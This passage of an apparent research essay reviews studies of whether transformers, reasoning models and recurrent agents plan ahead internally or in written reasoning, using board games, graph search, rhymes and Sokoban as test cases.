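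One explanation is the order of the layers. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that the lower layers usually work out the bridge entity and the upper layers then use it to find the answer. If the bridge entity appears too late, the remaining layers may not hold the second fact. To test this, the study fed the internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the bridge entity went through the layers that store facts again. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. The result suggests that some models fail because too few layers remain after the first step, a problem that looped transformers might ease.

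But even when the bridge entity is available in time, the higher layers sometimes don't use it, according to earlier research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) leaves open whether models chain separate facts through the bridge entity or store the combined relation as a single fact. This resembles the dispute over whether Leela calculates a line or recognises a long pattern.

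Writing a rhyme raises the same problem in a form closer to choosing a move. A poet with a rhyme word in mind chooses the earlier words of the line to fit it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calls this backward planning and distinguishes it from forward planning, in which a model represents a future word and that representation causes it to write the word later. In the study's poetry tests, models tracked the rhyme, but even large ones did not plan backward. When the researchers steered models towards a chosen word in prose, both kinds of planning appeared and grew with model size, with forward planning developing faster. Internal lookahead in a game is more like backward planning, since the future move has to affect the present one.

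### From minutes to plies

In the corner trap, O can reject square 3 with a short chain of steps that a person who knows the game can follow in a few seconds. The chain is no longer than the paths on which GPT-5.4 still beats chance. Writing out the 28 positions that prove square 3 loses and square 2 draws might take a few hundred tokens, well under GPT-5.5's horizon of 1,500.

These comparisons suggest that the strongest models of 2026 can take enough steps in a single pass to find the trap, though a model may still get it wrong. In Xu and colleagues' graphs, the prompt lists every connection, so each step is a lookup. In a game, the network has to compute each new position, find its threats and remember whose turn it is. A ply could easily take two or three steps of the kind Xu and colleagues counted. A depth of seven might then cover only two or three plies, enough for many traps in tic-tac-toe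 but not for a long combination in Connect Four.

The failures on two-hop questions explain how a model can miss even a short sequence of moves. It may know that X must block on 7 and that X on 7, 1 and 9 makes two threats, without combining the two facts before it answers. This is also plausibly why GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could predict the punishment for a blunder it had just made.

Lack of capacity is a more plausible explanation for failures by older models. If the horizon has doubled every year, a leading model three years before GPT-5.5 would have had about an eighth of its three minutes, or a little over 20 seconds. This rough extrapolation gives the models behind the best-known tic-tac-toe failures a horizon close to the time a careful person might spend on one move. When such a model answered with a bare digit and lost, it may have been unable to calculate the reply. A shortage of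 computation would be a less likely explanation for the same failure in a 2026 model.

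## Whether training leads transformers to learn search

A network can have enough layers for a short search and still never learn to do one, because training has to find the right weights among many others that fit the examples nearly as well. Some researchers therefore hold that a transformer can represent search, but that ordinary training often finds a simpler method. Chess networks don't settle this for language models, since they learned from the output of a search program. Path-finding puzzles are a cleaner test because a computer can generate as many as training needs, so scarce data can't explain a failure.

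### Unlimited data in three mixes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues gave small transformers a start, a goal and a list of one-way connections between points, and asked for the next point on a route to the goal. Finding a proof has the same form. If mammals are warm-blooded and warm-blooded animals can shiver, the route from "Alice is a mammal" to "Alice can shiver" goes through "Alice is warm-blooded". Training went much the same way when the researchers wrote the connections as sentences like these.

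The measure of difficulty was lookahead, the number of steps a network must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. A route of ten steps needs a lookahead of only two if every wrong branch ends after two. The networks had six layers with one attention head each, and unlike in a language model, every token could attend to every other. Training used 883 million freshly generated puzzles with up to 41 points.

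The outcome depended on the mix of training puzzles. Randomly connected graphs rarely need a lookahead above two, and a network trained on them was unreliable even at five. A network trained on star-shaped graphs did reasonably well on some other kinds but less well on the random ones. Saparov and colleagues also made a third mix that used each lookahead equally often and removed regularities that would let a network guess without searching. A network trained on this mix was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph. When they capped the training puzzles at a lookahead of 12, the network could also solve puzzles at 13 and 14, but none beyond that.

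Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer an explanation of what the wrong mix of training examples teaches. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can decide whether two points in a graph are connected if and only if the graph's connected points are at most 3ᴸ steps apart, which is 27 steps for three layers. Training examples within that limit push the network towards the exact method, while examples beyond it push the network towards a crude rule based on how many connections each point has. When they kept the training graphs within the limit, standard transformers learned the exact method too. A network can therefore end up relying on the crude rule because its training problems were too hard for it.

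### The algorithm that training found

Saparov and colleagues then worked out how their successful network solved a puzzle. They changed one attention weight at a time and marked the ones whose change lowered the score of the network's answer. They traced the marked weights back through the layers and altered parts of the input to find which facts each weight depended on.

In almost every puzzle examined, the network searched from all points at once. The vector for each point holds the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. Ma and Sojoudi analysed this route-joining technique in theory, and here the network learned it in training without being shown it. The analysis method detected no such search in a network with random weights.

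The network often merged smaller sets than it could have, because it had more layers than its training puzzles required. That would explain why it could handle lookaheads only slightly beyond 12. Merging sets is a method for one-player problems, so a network that has learned it has not learned minimax.

### Larger graphs and larger networks

When Saparov and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on larger and larger graphs, with 14 random initializations for each graph size, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero. Larger networks didn't solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 points, they reached an early plateau sooner, but their size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to get past it.

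Letting the network write out its search helped only partly. In one version, the network was given the points visited so far in a depth-first search and had to name the next one. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before backing up. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but the task still became harder to learn as graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples, but not less computation.

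Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training won't produce robust search in future transformers. They extrapolate a long way from networks far smaller than any language model, and they concede that much larger ones might behave differently. Xu and colleagues' results offer some support for the conclusion, since larger models gained little depth in their experiments too.

### The path-star task

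A simpler puzzle, the path-star task, had already persuaded some researchers that the usual way of training language models is at fault. It uses the star graphs that Xu and colleagues later adopted, with *D* arms of equal length and the connections given in random order. The model has to write out the whole arm that leads to the target, not just its first point, but its only real choice is which arm to start on.

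As before, the arms are S–a–b–c and S–d–e–f and the target is f, so the right answer is S d e f. In ordinary next-token training, the model predicts each token of this answer given the true earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones.

| Token to predict | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|
| S | Copying the centre from the question |
| d | Tracing the arm back from f to e to d |
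| e | Finding the connection that starts at d |
| f | Finding the connection that starts at e, or copying the target |

Three of the four tokens need no planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, call the lookup in the last two rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Their models, including pretrained ones, learned the cheat but never reliably learned to choose the arm. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, found that the network learned the centre first, then the target, then the points in between. Its choice of arm improved on the training graphs because it was memorising them, but stayed at chance, or 1/*D*, on new graphs.

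Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models could solve the task if training withheld the true earlier tokens, which makes the cheat impossible. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that training models to predict masked tokens also works, while next-token training stays at 50% accuracy on two arms. Results like these made next-token prediction look like the obstacle, and other groups designed new architectures to get around it.

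### How the same design came to solve it

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, kept the standard design, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones, and changed the training. He first confirmed that an eight-layer network fails even when the whole graph has nine points. Each of these changes then made the task learnable, at least on small graphs:

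- Hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens during training.
- Training the network to rank all the remaining points of the arm, not just the next one.
- Choosing the target from anywhere on the arm, not only its end.
- Mixing arms of different lengths.
- Training on arms with side branches, then testing on plain arms.

Some of these changes leave the cheat available, so the cheat can't be the whole cause of the failure. The original task contains only the full-length problem, and Frydenlund argues that the changes help because each one adds easier versions of it. A target two steps from the centre requires part of the tracing needed for one four steps away, so the network can learn the procedure in stages.

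Xu and colleagues' results on star graphs support this account. Their small transformer had to name only the first point, so it couldn't use the cheat of reading later tokens, yet it failed beyond three steps. During training, it first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, then either discovered the whole procedure or began to memorise graphs. Adding layers and attention heads didn't help. Xu and colleagues attribute Saparov and colleagues' better results to training on a mix of depths, since a network that has learned a short search can do a longer one with just one more round of the same computation.

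All of Frydenlund's remedies fail as arms become longer or more numerous. He also warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general. In one experiment, he had the network first output the start and end of every arm as a pair, which would have revealed the answer. It succeeded in only 4 of 80 runs, so he suspects the hard part is assembling an arm from scattered connections, not planning.

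His work also shows how negative results can mislead. Another group had reported that choosing targets from anywhere on the arm failed. When Frydenlund repeated this under the original conditions, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, so a few runs could easily all have failed. Someone who stopped there would have blamed the architecture or next-token prediction for a fault in the training set.

### The same pattern in a game record

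Good play from the corner trap runs O 2, X 8, O 7, X 3, O 6, X 4. After O's first move, every move blocks an immediate threat, so a network can predict it by checking the current board for two in a row. Only the first move needs lookahead, so a model trained to continue this sequence would have five easy tokens to predict and one hard one, much like in the path-star task.

But complete games, unlike the path-star task, also include short versions of the long problem, because each game passes through positions three, two and one plies from the end. If Frydenlund is right, training on a large collection of games should teach lookahead better than training on path-star puzzles. In tic-tac-toe, though, a network can lower its training error more easily by storing moves than by searching, so it might play perfectly without any training pressure to search. In Connect Four, a network would soon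 run out of room to store moves.

### Searching a tree that someone else supplies

A player who searches has to work out which positions can follow, judge them, and decide which to examine next. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, isolated the last of these tasks. At each step, the model picks one position from those revealed so far. A program then returns the positions that follow it and a noisy estimate of the average reward reachable from it. The aim is to find the finished position with the highest reward in a limited number of steps.

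They constructed weights for this task by hand. Three layers are enough to always pick the unvisited position whose parent scored highest. Twelve layers are enough for the rule used in Monte Carlo tree search, which favours branches that have given good results so far and branches the search has explored little. For 50 steps with two choices each, the vectors need 110 numbers for the first rule and 726 for the second, well within the size used in language models. The construction assumes an idealised transformer whose feed-forward step can compute any function, so it doesn't show that a real transformer of the same size could follow these rules.

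Eight-layer transformers also learned such rules from recorded searches and scored about as well as the programs they imitated. The probabilities they gave each possible next step nearly matched the programs' for the simpler rules but differed considerably for the rules that work down the tree from the top. On those rules, they were getting similar results by a somewhat different procedure.

Language models without this training did poorly. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-8B and variants of these on 200 trees, each six plies deep with two successors to every position, and allowed 50 steps. Qwen3-8B did about as well as a program that picks unvisited positions at random, and it did worse with its reasoning mode on. The leading models of 2026, which were not tested, may do better.

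Fine-tuning greatly improved performance on another task, in which the model has to get from one academic paper to another through papers by the same co-authors. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B found the target paper.

| | Model chooses the next paper | Search program chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.2% | 28.6% |
| After fine-tuning on recorded searches | 50.0% | 54.8% |

Kim and colleagues read this as evidence that targeted training unlocks search ability, but I think most of the gain probably came from better scoring. In the right-hand column, the search program makes the choices both before and after fine-tuning, and the model only scores the papers, yet the success rate still nearly doubles.

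In all of these tests, the model searches over many forward passes, with earlier steps recorded in the text. The tests therefore show how well a model manages a search, but they give little evidence about whether it could carry one out internally.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Ordinary text contains no records of search, but training a model to predict it can still reward some preparation for later words. In a comment on the LessWrong post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, someone who appears to have worked on the research gives the example of a model answering "An astronomer" when asked who studies the stars. To write "An" rather than "A", the model must already have settled on a word that begins with a vowel.

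The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and pick a rhyme when it reached the end.

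They then intervened on those features. When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and added a feature for "green", the model became likely to end the line with "green". The same change at any other token had no effect on the last word. The intervention at the line break also changed the words leading up to the last one. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model no longer set up a comparison with "like" and wrote towards "habit" instead. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end on that word 70% of the time.

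This is stronger evidence than finding a future word with a probe, because the planned word shaped the words leading up to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from those successes. The finding is good evidence that a language model can plan a line this way, but weak evidence of how often it does.

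### Looking for the same thing in open models

Other groups have since looked for such planning in models whose weights are public, with mixed results. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on the carrot couplet. The model ended its line with "habit", which rhymes, but showed no sign of having picked the word in advance. Two models can therefore write equally good couplets even if only one of them plans.

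Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested more than ten model sizes across the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. A probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But replacing the model's state at that point changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models used the rhyming word in the first line when they produced the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on the evidence that adding a steering signal changed their rhymes. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can respond to a signal added at the line break without normally relying on the information there.

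Planning one word ahead is easier to find. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* had Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer "accountant" requires "an". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made correct answers less likely, and amplifying them helped the models that had failed. In a similar test, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that number to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

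### A rhyme has no opponent

Choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next resembles refusing square 3 because X would reply on 7. In both cases the current choice depends on what is expected to come later, so these results are evidence against the claim that a model trained on next-token prediction never looks past the next token.

The resemblance weakens once O has to compare moves. The answer to the question is "accountant" whichever article the model chooses, so the model has only one future to prepare for. In the trap, X's reply depends on O's move, since X answers 3 with 7 and 2 with 8. O must predict the reply to each move and judge the position that results. Claude 3.5 Haiku did have two rhymes active at once as possible endings for a line, but Lindsey and colleagues did not find it working out what would follow from each.

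The poet also writes every word between the line break and the rhyme, so nobody tries to stop the line from reaching "rabbit". A player who plans this way would pick a winning pattern and move towards it, as beginners often do, and would lose to an opponent who sees it coming. To find the edge square, O has to represent a move that X will choose because it is bad for O. None of the rhyme experiments tests for this, and the evidence from Leela is also weakest on the opponent's replies.

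## Whether written-out lookahead decides the move

The limits on a single forward pass matter much less when a model can write before it answers, because each pass can build on what earlier passes wrote. So when a reasoning model writes at length and still picks a bad move, as the strongest models in TTT-Bench often did in the cube game, the depth of one pass can't be the whole explanation. The model may have overlooked the reply that mattered or got the board wrong while writing. It may also have worked out the reply correctly and then chosen a move that ignored it. Researchers can't distinguish these failures from win rates, so they have to compare the written reasoning with the move.

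### Turning reasoning into trees

Chen and colleagues made this comparison in May 2026 with four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 grid. Players could use any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces fall. The tournament had 27 entries, with a few models entered twice at different reasoning settings. Every pair played four games, 1,404 in all. The makers of the best-known commercial models release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 entries whose full reasoning was available, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Those 14 entries produced 9,696 reasoning traces, one per turn.

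GPT-5 then read each trace and arranged every move the model had explicitly considered into a tree. For example, if a model in the corner trap wrote, "I could take 3, but then X takes 7. Or I take 2," its tree would have two first moves, 3 and 2, with the reply 7 below the 3. The tree's breadth would be two moves and its depth two plies.

To check GPT-5's work, a person transcribed 140 traces into trees by hand. The person's tree and GPT-5's had the same depth in 98.6% of cases and the same breadth in 87.9%, and they matched completely in 75%. GPT-5 missed more moves at greater depths, but it also added wrong ones at about the same rate, so the total number of moves matched at every depth.

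The hand-made trees contain 800 first moves, 186 opponent replies and 164 moves beyond that. A typical trace considered between five and six first moves, and at least three quarters of all first moves had no written reply. Minimax needs the opponent's best reply to every candidate move, so most of these trees contained far too few replies for it.

### Breadth, depth and winning

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS 120B is the cleanest comparison because it played at medium and high reasoning effort with the same weights. It wrote larger trees and won more at high effort.

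The trees were shallow. The models' average maximum depths ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78. In a 2023 study of people playing the same game, van Opheusden and colleagues inferred that players look 4 to 6 plies ahead and that experts look further than beginners.

Chen and colleagues then used a linear regression to predict win rate from breadth and depth together. The coefficient for breadth was 0.075 (*p* = 0.0025), and the coefficient for depth was indistinguishable from zero (−0.015, *p* = 0.82). They conclude that stronger models win mainly by considering more candidates.

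That conclusion rests on one data point per model, and the models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so the two effects are hard to separate. Few models searched deeply. The regression is therefore weak evidence about how well a model would play if it routinely looked five plies ahead.

### Predicting the move from the tree

A model could write out a deep line of play and then choose its move without using it. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared several formulas that predict a model's move from its tree. Every formula scores a position *s* with the same function, *h*(*s*), which counts patterns such as two or three pieces in a row that the other side hasn't blocked and adds a bonus for pieces near the centre. They fitted the weights separately for each language model.

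The full-tree formula applies *h* at the end of every written line and passes the values back by minimax. The myopic formula applies *h* to the position right after each candidate move and ignores everything deeper. A third formula mixes the two:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,\max_{s'}V(s')$$

with a minimum in place of the maximum when the opponent is to move. At γ = 0 this is the myopic formula, and at γ = 1 it is the full-tree formula. A softmax turns the resulting scores into move probabilities.

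In the corner trap, the myopic formula would score square 3 above an edge square, because a corner closes more of X's lines. The full-tree formula would also include the position after X's reply on 7, where X has two open threats, and this would lower square 3's score. A player who follows the myopic formula could therefore write out the refutation of a move and play the move anyway.

The myopic formula fitted better for all 13 models with enough usable trees. On turns where only one of the two formulas predicted the move correctly, the myopic formula did so 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. In van Opheusden and colleagues' work, the tree-search formula predicted people's moves better than the myopic one.

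A poorly chosen *h* could produce this result, since including deep positions doesn't help if *h* scores them inaccurately. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 15 more general features. The myopic formula still fitted better for all 13 models, and γ was zero for ten of them. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS 120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS 120B at medium effort. They call these values small, but 0.44 gives the deeper positions nearly half the weight, so the claim that deeper moves don't count is too strong, at least for GPT-OSS.

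The thin trees cause another problem. When only some candidates have a written reply, the full-tree formula compares positions in which the model has just moved with positions in which the opponent has just answered. A position usually looks better to the player who has just moved, so the formula probably undervalues the moves a model examined most closely, which may often be the ones it plays. The fitted weights include a factor for whose turn it is, which should correct some of this. Chen and colleagues also simulated players that followed each formula, and their fitting procedure identified the right formula for 12 of the 13 models. This check can't rule out that real models follow some other rule that looks more myopic than minimax.

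A myopic player in this sense can still pay attention to the opponent. One fitted parameter sets how heavily the opponent's threats count in the position after the model's own move, and models with higher values won more. If the opponent has an open three at that point, the game is about to be lost, so a player who weighs such threats heavily gets the benefit of considering the opponent's reply without writing it down. A language model's judgement of a position also comes from its forward passes, which may include some internal lookahead. The result concerns how models use the lookahead they write out and leaves open how much they do internally.

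For models that considered only a few moves, the list of candidates alone predicted much of the choice. Those models had made most of the decision by the time they chose which moves to write about.

### Deleting the lookahead

Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it belonged to and the ply of every move it simulated. They then deleted some paragraphs, gave the model the shortened reasoning as its own, and let it write at most 64 more tokens, enough for a move but not for a new analysis. The table shows how often the move changed in each model. The control column shows how often it changed when the same edits were made to the largest branch about a move the model had rejected.

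| Edit to the reasoning | Branch of the chosen move | Control branch |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Put back paragraphs that simulate only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also put back paragraphs that simulate only replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision from the written reasoning changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Deleting everything about the chosen move had a large effect, so the reasoning does influence the choice. But restoring the paragraphs about the candidate move itself brought back nearly all of that influence, so the models hardly needed their written replies and counter-replies to arrive at the same move.

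The way the paragraphs were labeled weakens the conclusion that lookahead played no part. A paragraph such as "so this square looks strongest" names only the candidate move, even if the model wrote it after several plies of analysis, so the experiment would have put it back with the other first-move paragraphs. A model that looked ahead, wrote down a verdict and relied on it would produce much the same numbers. The experiment shows that the models didn't need to reread their lookahead, but the lookahead may already have shaped what they wrote next.

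The first row also shows that the models still picked the same move in 40% to 68% of turns after every paragraph about it was removed. They may have relied on the opening paragraphs, where they describe the board and scan for threats, or judged the position within the few passes that remained. Either way, much of the decision didn't depend on the written analysis of the move.

### Why a model might ignore what it wrote

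Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, which could all be true. Attention may be bad at collecting values from a tree scattered over thousands of tokens. The models may have learned to look for striking threats instead of using minimax. Ignoring distant positions may also be sensible, because a model that often misjudges them would play worse if it relied on them.

Results from other studies make the last explanation plausible for some models. In the general game-playing tests by Świechowski and colleagues, GPT-OSS 120B usually gave the right position after one move but the wrong one after five, which would make its written-out lookahead a poor guide at that depth.

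Nagar and Tan found a similar problem in their small tic-tac-toe model. In one position, X held the top and centre squares of the middle column, O held the bottom square, and the other six squares were free. The model wrote that there were two O pieces and one empty square, but still chose an optimal move. Moves to four of the six free squares lead to a draw, so the choice could easily have been luck. But the written description can't explain why the move was good. Nagar and Tan suspect that the model relied on features of the prompt, and they would trust measurements inside the network over the written reasoning.

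Chen and colleagues also point out that thinking longer takes people time and effort, which gives them a reason to drop deliberation that doesn't help. Language models seem largely insensitive to that time and effort, and a model can go on writing deep lines of play that never affect its move.

The study covers one game and includes none of the leading models of 2026. The comparison with people also needs care, because Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred their players' trees from the moves they played, whereas Chen and colleagues read the models' trees from text and counted only the moves it named. The human figure of 4 to 6 plies could therefore include unspoken thought, while the models' figure of 1.78 excludes any internal lookahead.

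### Training a model to write out a search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model whose written-out lookahead decides its move. They used a language model's design but trained the model only on text about board games. They call their method "internal search" because the model runs the search without an outside program. But it writes out every step, so this is not internal lookahead in the sense used so far.

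The starting model had 2.7 billion parameters and learned chess from 3.1 billion positions that the engine Stockfish had evaluated. It reads a position and writes out the legal moves, each with an estimated chance of winning, given as one of 64 special tokens that stand for ranges of probability. It also learned to write the new position after a move, and did this correctly 99.6% of the time on randomly generated boards. The positions in its written lines were therefore much more reliable than those of most general language models.

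The researchers then built game trees from Stockfish's evaluations, wrote them out as text, and trained the model further on a mixture of 40% trees and 60% ordinary examples. The prompt sets the breadth and depth of the search. The model first rates all the moves in the current position. For each of the top moves, it writes the resulting position, rates the opponent's replies and names the best reply. Finally, it lists the top moves again with their revised values and picks the one with the highest value.

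In one example with Black to move and a breadth of three, the model wrote the following values:

| Black's move | First estimate for Black | White's best reply | Revised estimate for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to d6 | 0.55 | Queen takes d6 | 0.50 |
| Queen takes g6 | 0.52 | Knight to f4 | 0.66 |
| Rook to e2 | 0.50 | Knight to f4 | 0.50 |

In its first estimates, the model favored moving the queen to d6. After considering White's replies, it switched to capturing on g6, the only winning move. In the corner trap, O likewise has to give up an attractive move because of the opponent's answer.

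In 5,980 positions, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and its chess rating rose as the prompt asked for larger trees.

The gain was modest, though. Schultz and colleagues plotted the ratings on an axis that runs from about 2870 to 2930, so written search added at most about 60 points. By the Elo formula, a model with a 60-point advantage would score about 59% against the same model without search. The rating without search rose by nearly as much, from 2875 to 2923, when the software averaged over the model's estimates for the 64 ranges instead of taking the most probable range.

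The largest written tree, with a breadth of four and a depth of two, contains only 21 positions. A separate program that used the same model to evaluate 2,000 positions per move reached a rating of about 3209, but it took around 12 minutes per move, and Schultz and colleagues warn that their ratings for the slow searches aren't accurate. With 100 positions per move, the program gained 118 points over the plain model in chess and 244 in Connect Four, so calculation seems to matter more in Connect Four.

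### What the training supplied

Both groups' models wrote game trees, but only Schultz and colleagues trained theirs to use them, with text that gave the correct value of each position and the correct decision at each branching point. The format also helps with the problem in Chen and colleagues' first explanation, because the model copies the value of each line into a short list at the end. The model then only has to find the largest of a few nearby numbers, so no pass has to gather values from all over the text.

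Nagar and Tan's reward ignored what their model wrote about future positions, and some of its plans were wrong about the board. The difference in training plausibly explains why the results differ, although the models also differ in size, and Nagar and Tan's was trained far less. Schultz and colleagues didn't delete parts of their model's trees to see whether the move changed, so their evidence that it uses deep lines is the rise in rating and examples like the one above.

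Later work by Shen, Li and colleagues also supports this. Their larger chess models benefited from learning to write out continuations. Chen and colleagues suggest training general reasoning models similarly, rewarding the use of deep lookahead as well as the final result.

That would be much harder outside board games. Schultz and colleagues could get a value for every chess position from Stockfish, and for Connect Four and Hex positions from solvers. They leave open how to define such values for ordinary conversation, where no program can calculate how good a position is.

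## Whether reusing layers gives a network more lookahead

A model that answers without first writing out its reasoning can use only its layers, and it has the same number of them for every game position. Some researchers see this fixed depth as the real obstacle to lookahead. They propose recurrence, which means running the same layers again on their own output, so the network can take more steps on a hard position without more weights.

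Minimax seems well suited to reusing layers, because the rule for working out a position's value is the same at every ply, apart from the switch between maximum and minimum. An ordinary transformer has to learn that step separately in each layer that uses it, whereas a looped transformer could learn it once and repeat it. Feeding a hidden state back into an earlier layer can help even a network that wasn't built for it, as it did with the two-hop questions in *Hopping Too Late*.

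But looping adds steps without making the network's vectors longer. A network that compares many lines of play in a game like Connect Four has to store them in those vectors, so looping could remove the limit on depth while leaving the limit on width in place.

### How a looped transformer works

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) introduced a looped transformer in *Universal Transformers*. They pointed out that standard transformers fail at tasks as simple as copying a string when the string is longer than any in training. Their looped model did better than the standard transformer on a wide range of algorithmic and language tasks.

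Many later designs loop only the middle of the network. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model with 3.5 billion parameters in three parts: a prelude *P* that reads the text, a block *R* that repeats, and a coda *C* that produces the next token's probabilities *p*. With *r* loops, the model computes

$$e=P(x),\qquad s_i=R(e,\,s_{i-1})\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,r,\qquad p=C(s_r)$$

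where *x* is the text and the starting state *s*₀ is a set of random numbers. The block receives *e* again in every loop. Without it, the outcome would depend only on the starting state. In a board game, this means that the network has the position in front of it at every step.

The number of layers that a token passes through is called the effective depth. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) writes it as

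$$L_{\text{eff}}=L_{\text{fixed}}+T\,L_{\text{loop}}$$

for *T* loops. Geiping and colleagues' model has two layers in the prelude, four in the block and two in the coda, so 32 loops give it an effective depth of 4 + 32 × 4 = 132 from only eight real layers. Looping can also save parameters at a given depth. In the designs that *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares, all with an effective depth of 20, a model that loops its middle part eight times has about 31% of the parameters of an unlooped model of the same width.

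A network trained with the same number of loops every time might learn steps that work only at that number, so Geiping and colleagues drew the number at random for each small batch of text, with an average of about 32. Training also has to store the intermediate results of every loop it uses to adjust the weights, which takes a lot of memory, so they used only the last eight loops. The training text needed no worked examples of reasoning.

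Researchers can also turn an already trained model into a looped one. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) splits a pretrained 16-layer model into a prelude of seven layers, a block of four and a coda of five, then continues ordinary training with a random number of loops through the block.

### How it stops

The Universal Transformer used a rule called adaptive computation time, which lets each token stop after a different number of loops. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) applies it in a small network with 3.2 million parameters. After loop *k*, a small unit gives each token a halting probability *p*ₖ, and the token stops at loop *N*, when these probabilities add up to about 1. The output is a weighted average of the states *h*ₖ from all the loops:

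$$\text{output}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}w_k h_k,\qquad w_k=p_k\ \text{ for } k<N,\qquad w_N=1-\sum_{k<N}p_k$$

If the halting probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the token stops after three loops, which get weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Training adds a small penalty for each loop to discourage unnecessary ones.

Averaging across loops can weaken lookahead. Suppose that in the corner trap the first two loops favor square 3, and the third finds X's reply on 7. With the weights above, half of the output would still come from states that don't account for that reply. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) avoids this by using only the final state.

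*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists designs with simpler stopping rules, including one that stops when the state hardly changes between loops and another that always runs a fixed number of loops. None of these rules checks whether the network has considered the opponent's best reply, so the state can settle, or a halting unit can fire, on a move that one more ply would refute.

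### Agents that push boxes

Some of the best evidence that recurrence helps a network plan comes from non-transformer agents that play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained an agent on Sokoban by reward alone, without giving it the rules or a search program. Its network updates a state for every square of the grid from the states of nearby squares. The best all-round version has three layers and runs them three times before each move, for nine steps in sequence. It also carries its state from one move to the next. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 96% for a large network without recurrence.

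They then made trained agents wait for up to ten steps before the first move. The board didn't change while they waited, but the agents solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A table of stored moves would gain nothing from waiting, so the network must have been doing some computation that benefited from the extra steps.

The network could also play well without repeating layers within a move. On the medium levels, a version with nine different layers that ran once per move learned more slowly at first but reached 94%, against 91.5% for the version that ran three layers three times. The nine-layer version used more parameters. A single layer that ran nine times did worse than three layers that ran three times. The nine-layer agent still carried its state between moves, so this comparison concerns loops within a move and not recurrence as a whole.

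### Reading a plan inside the agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent of the same design. They trained one probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would step onto each square. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the agent first formed a short route blocked by a wall, then replaced it with a longer one.

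Making the agent wait for five steps gave it 15 more runs through its layers. Over those runs, the arrows matched its later moves more and more closely, so extra computation alone improved the plan.

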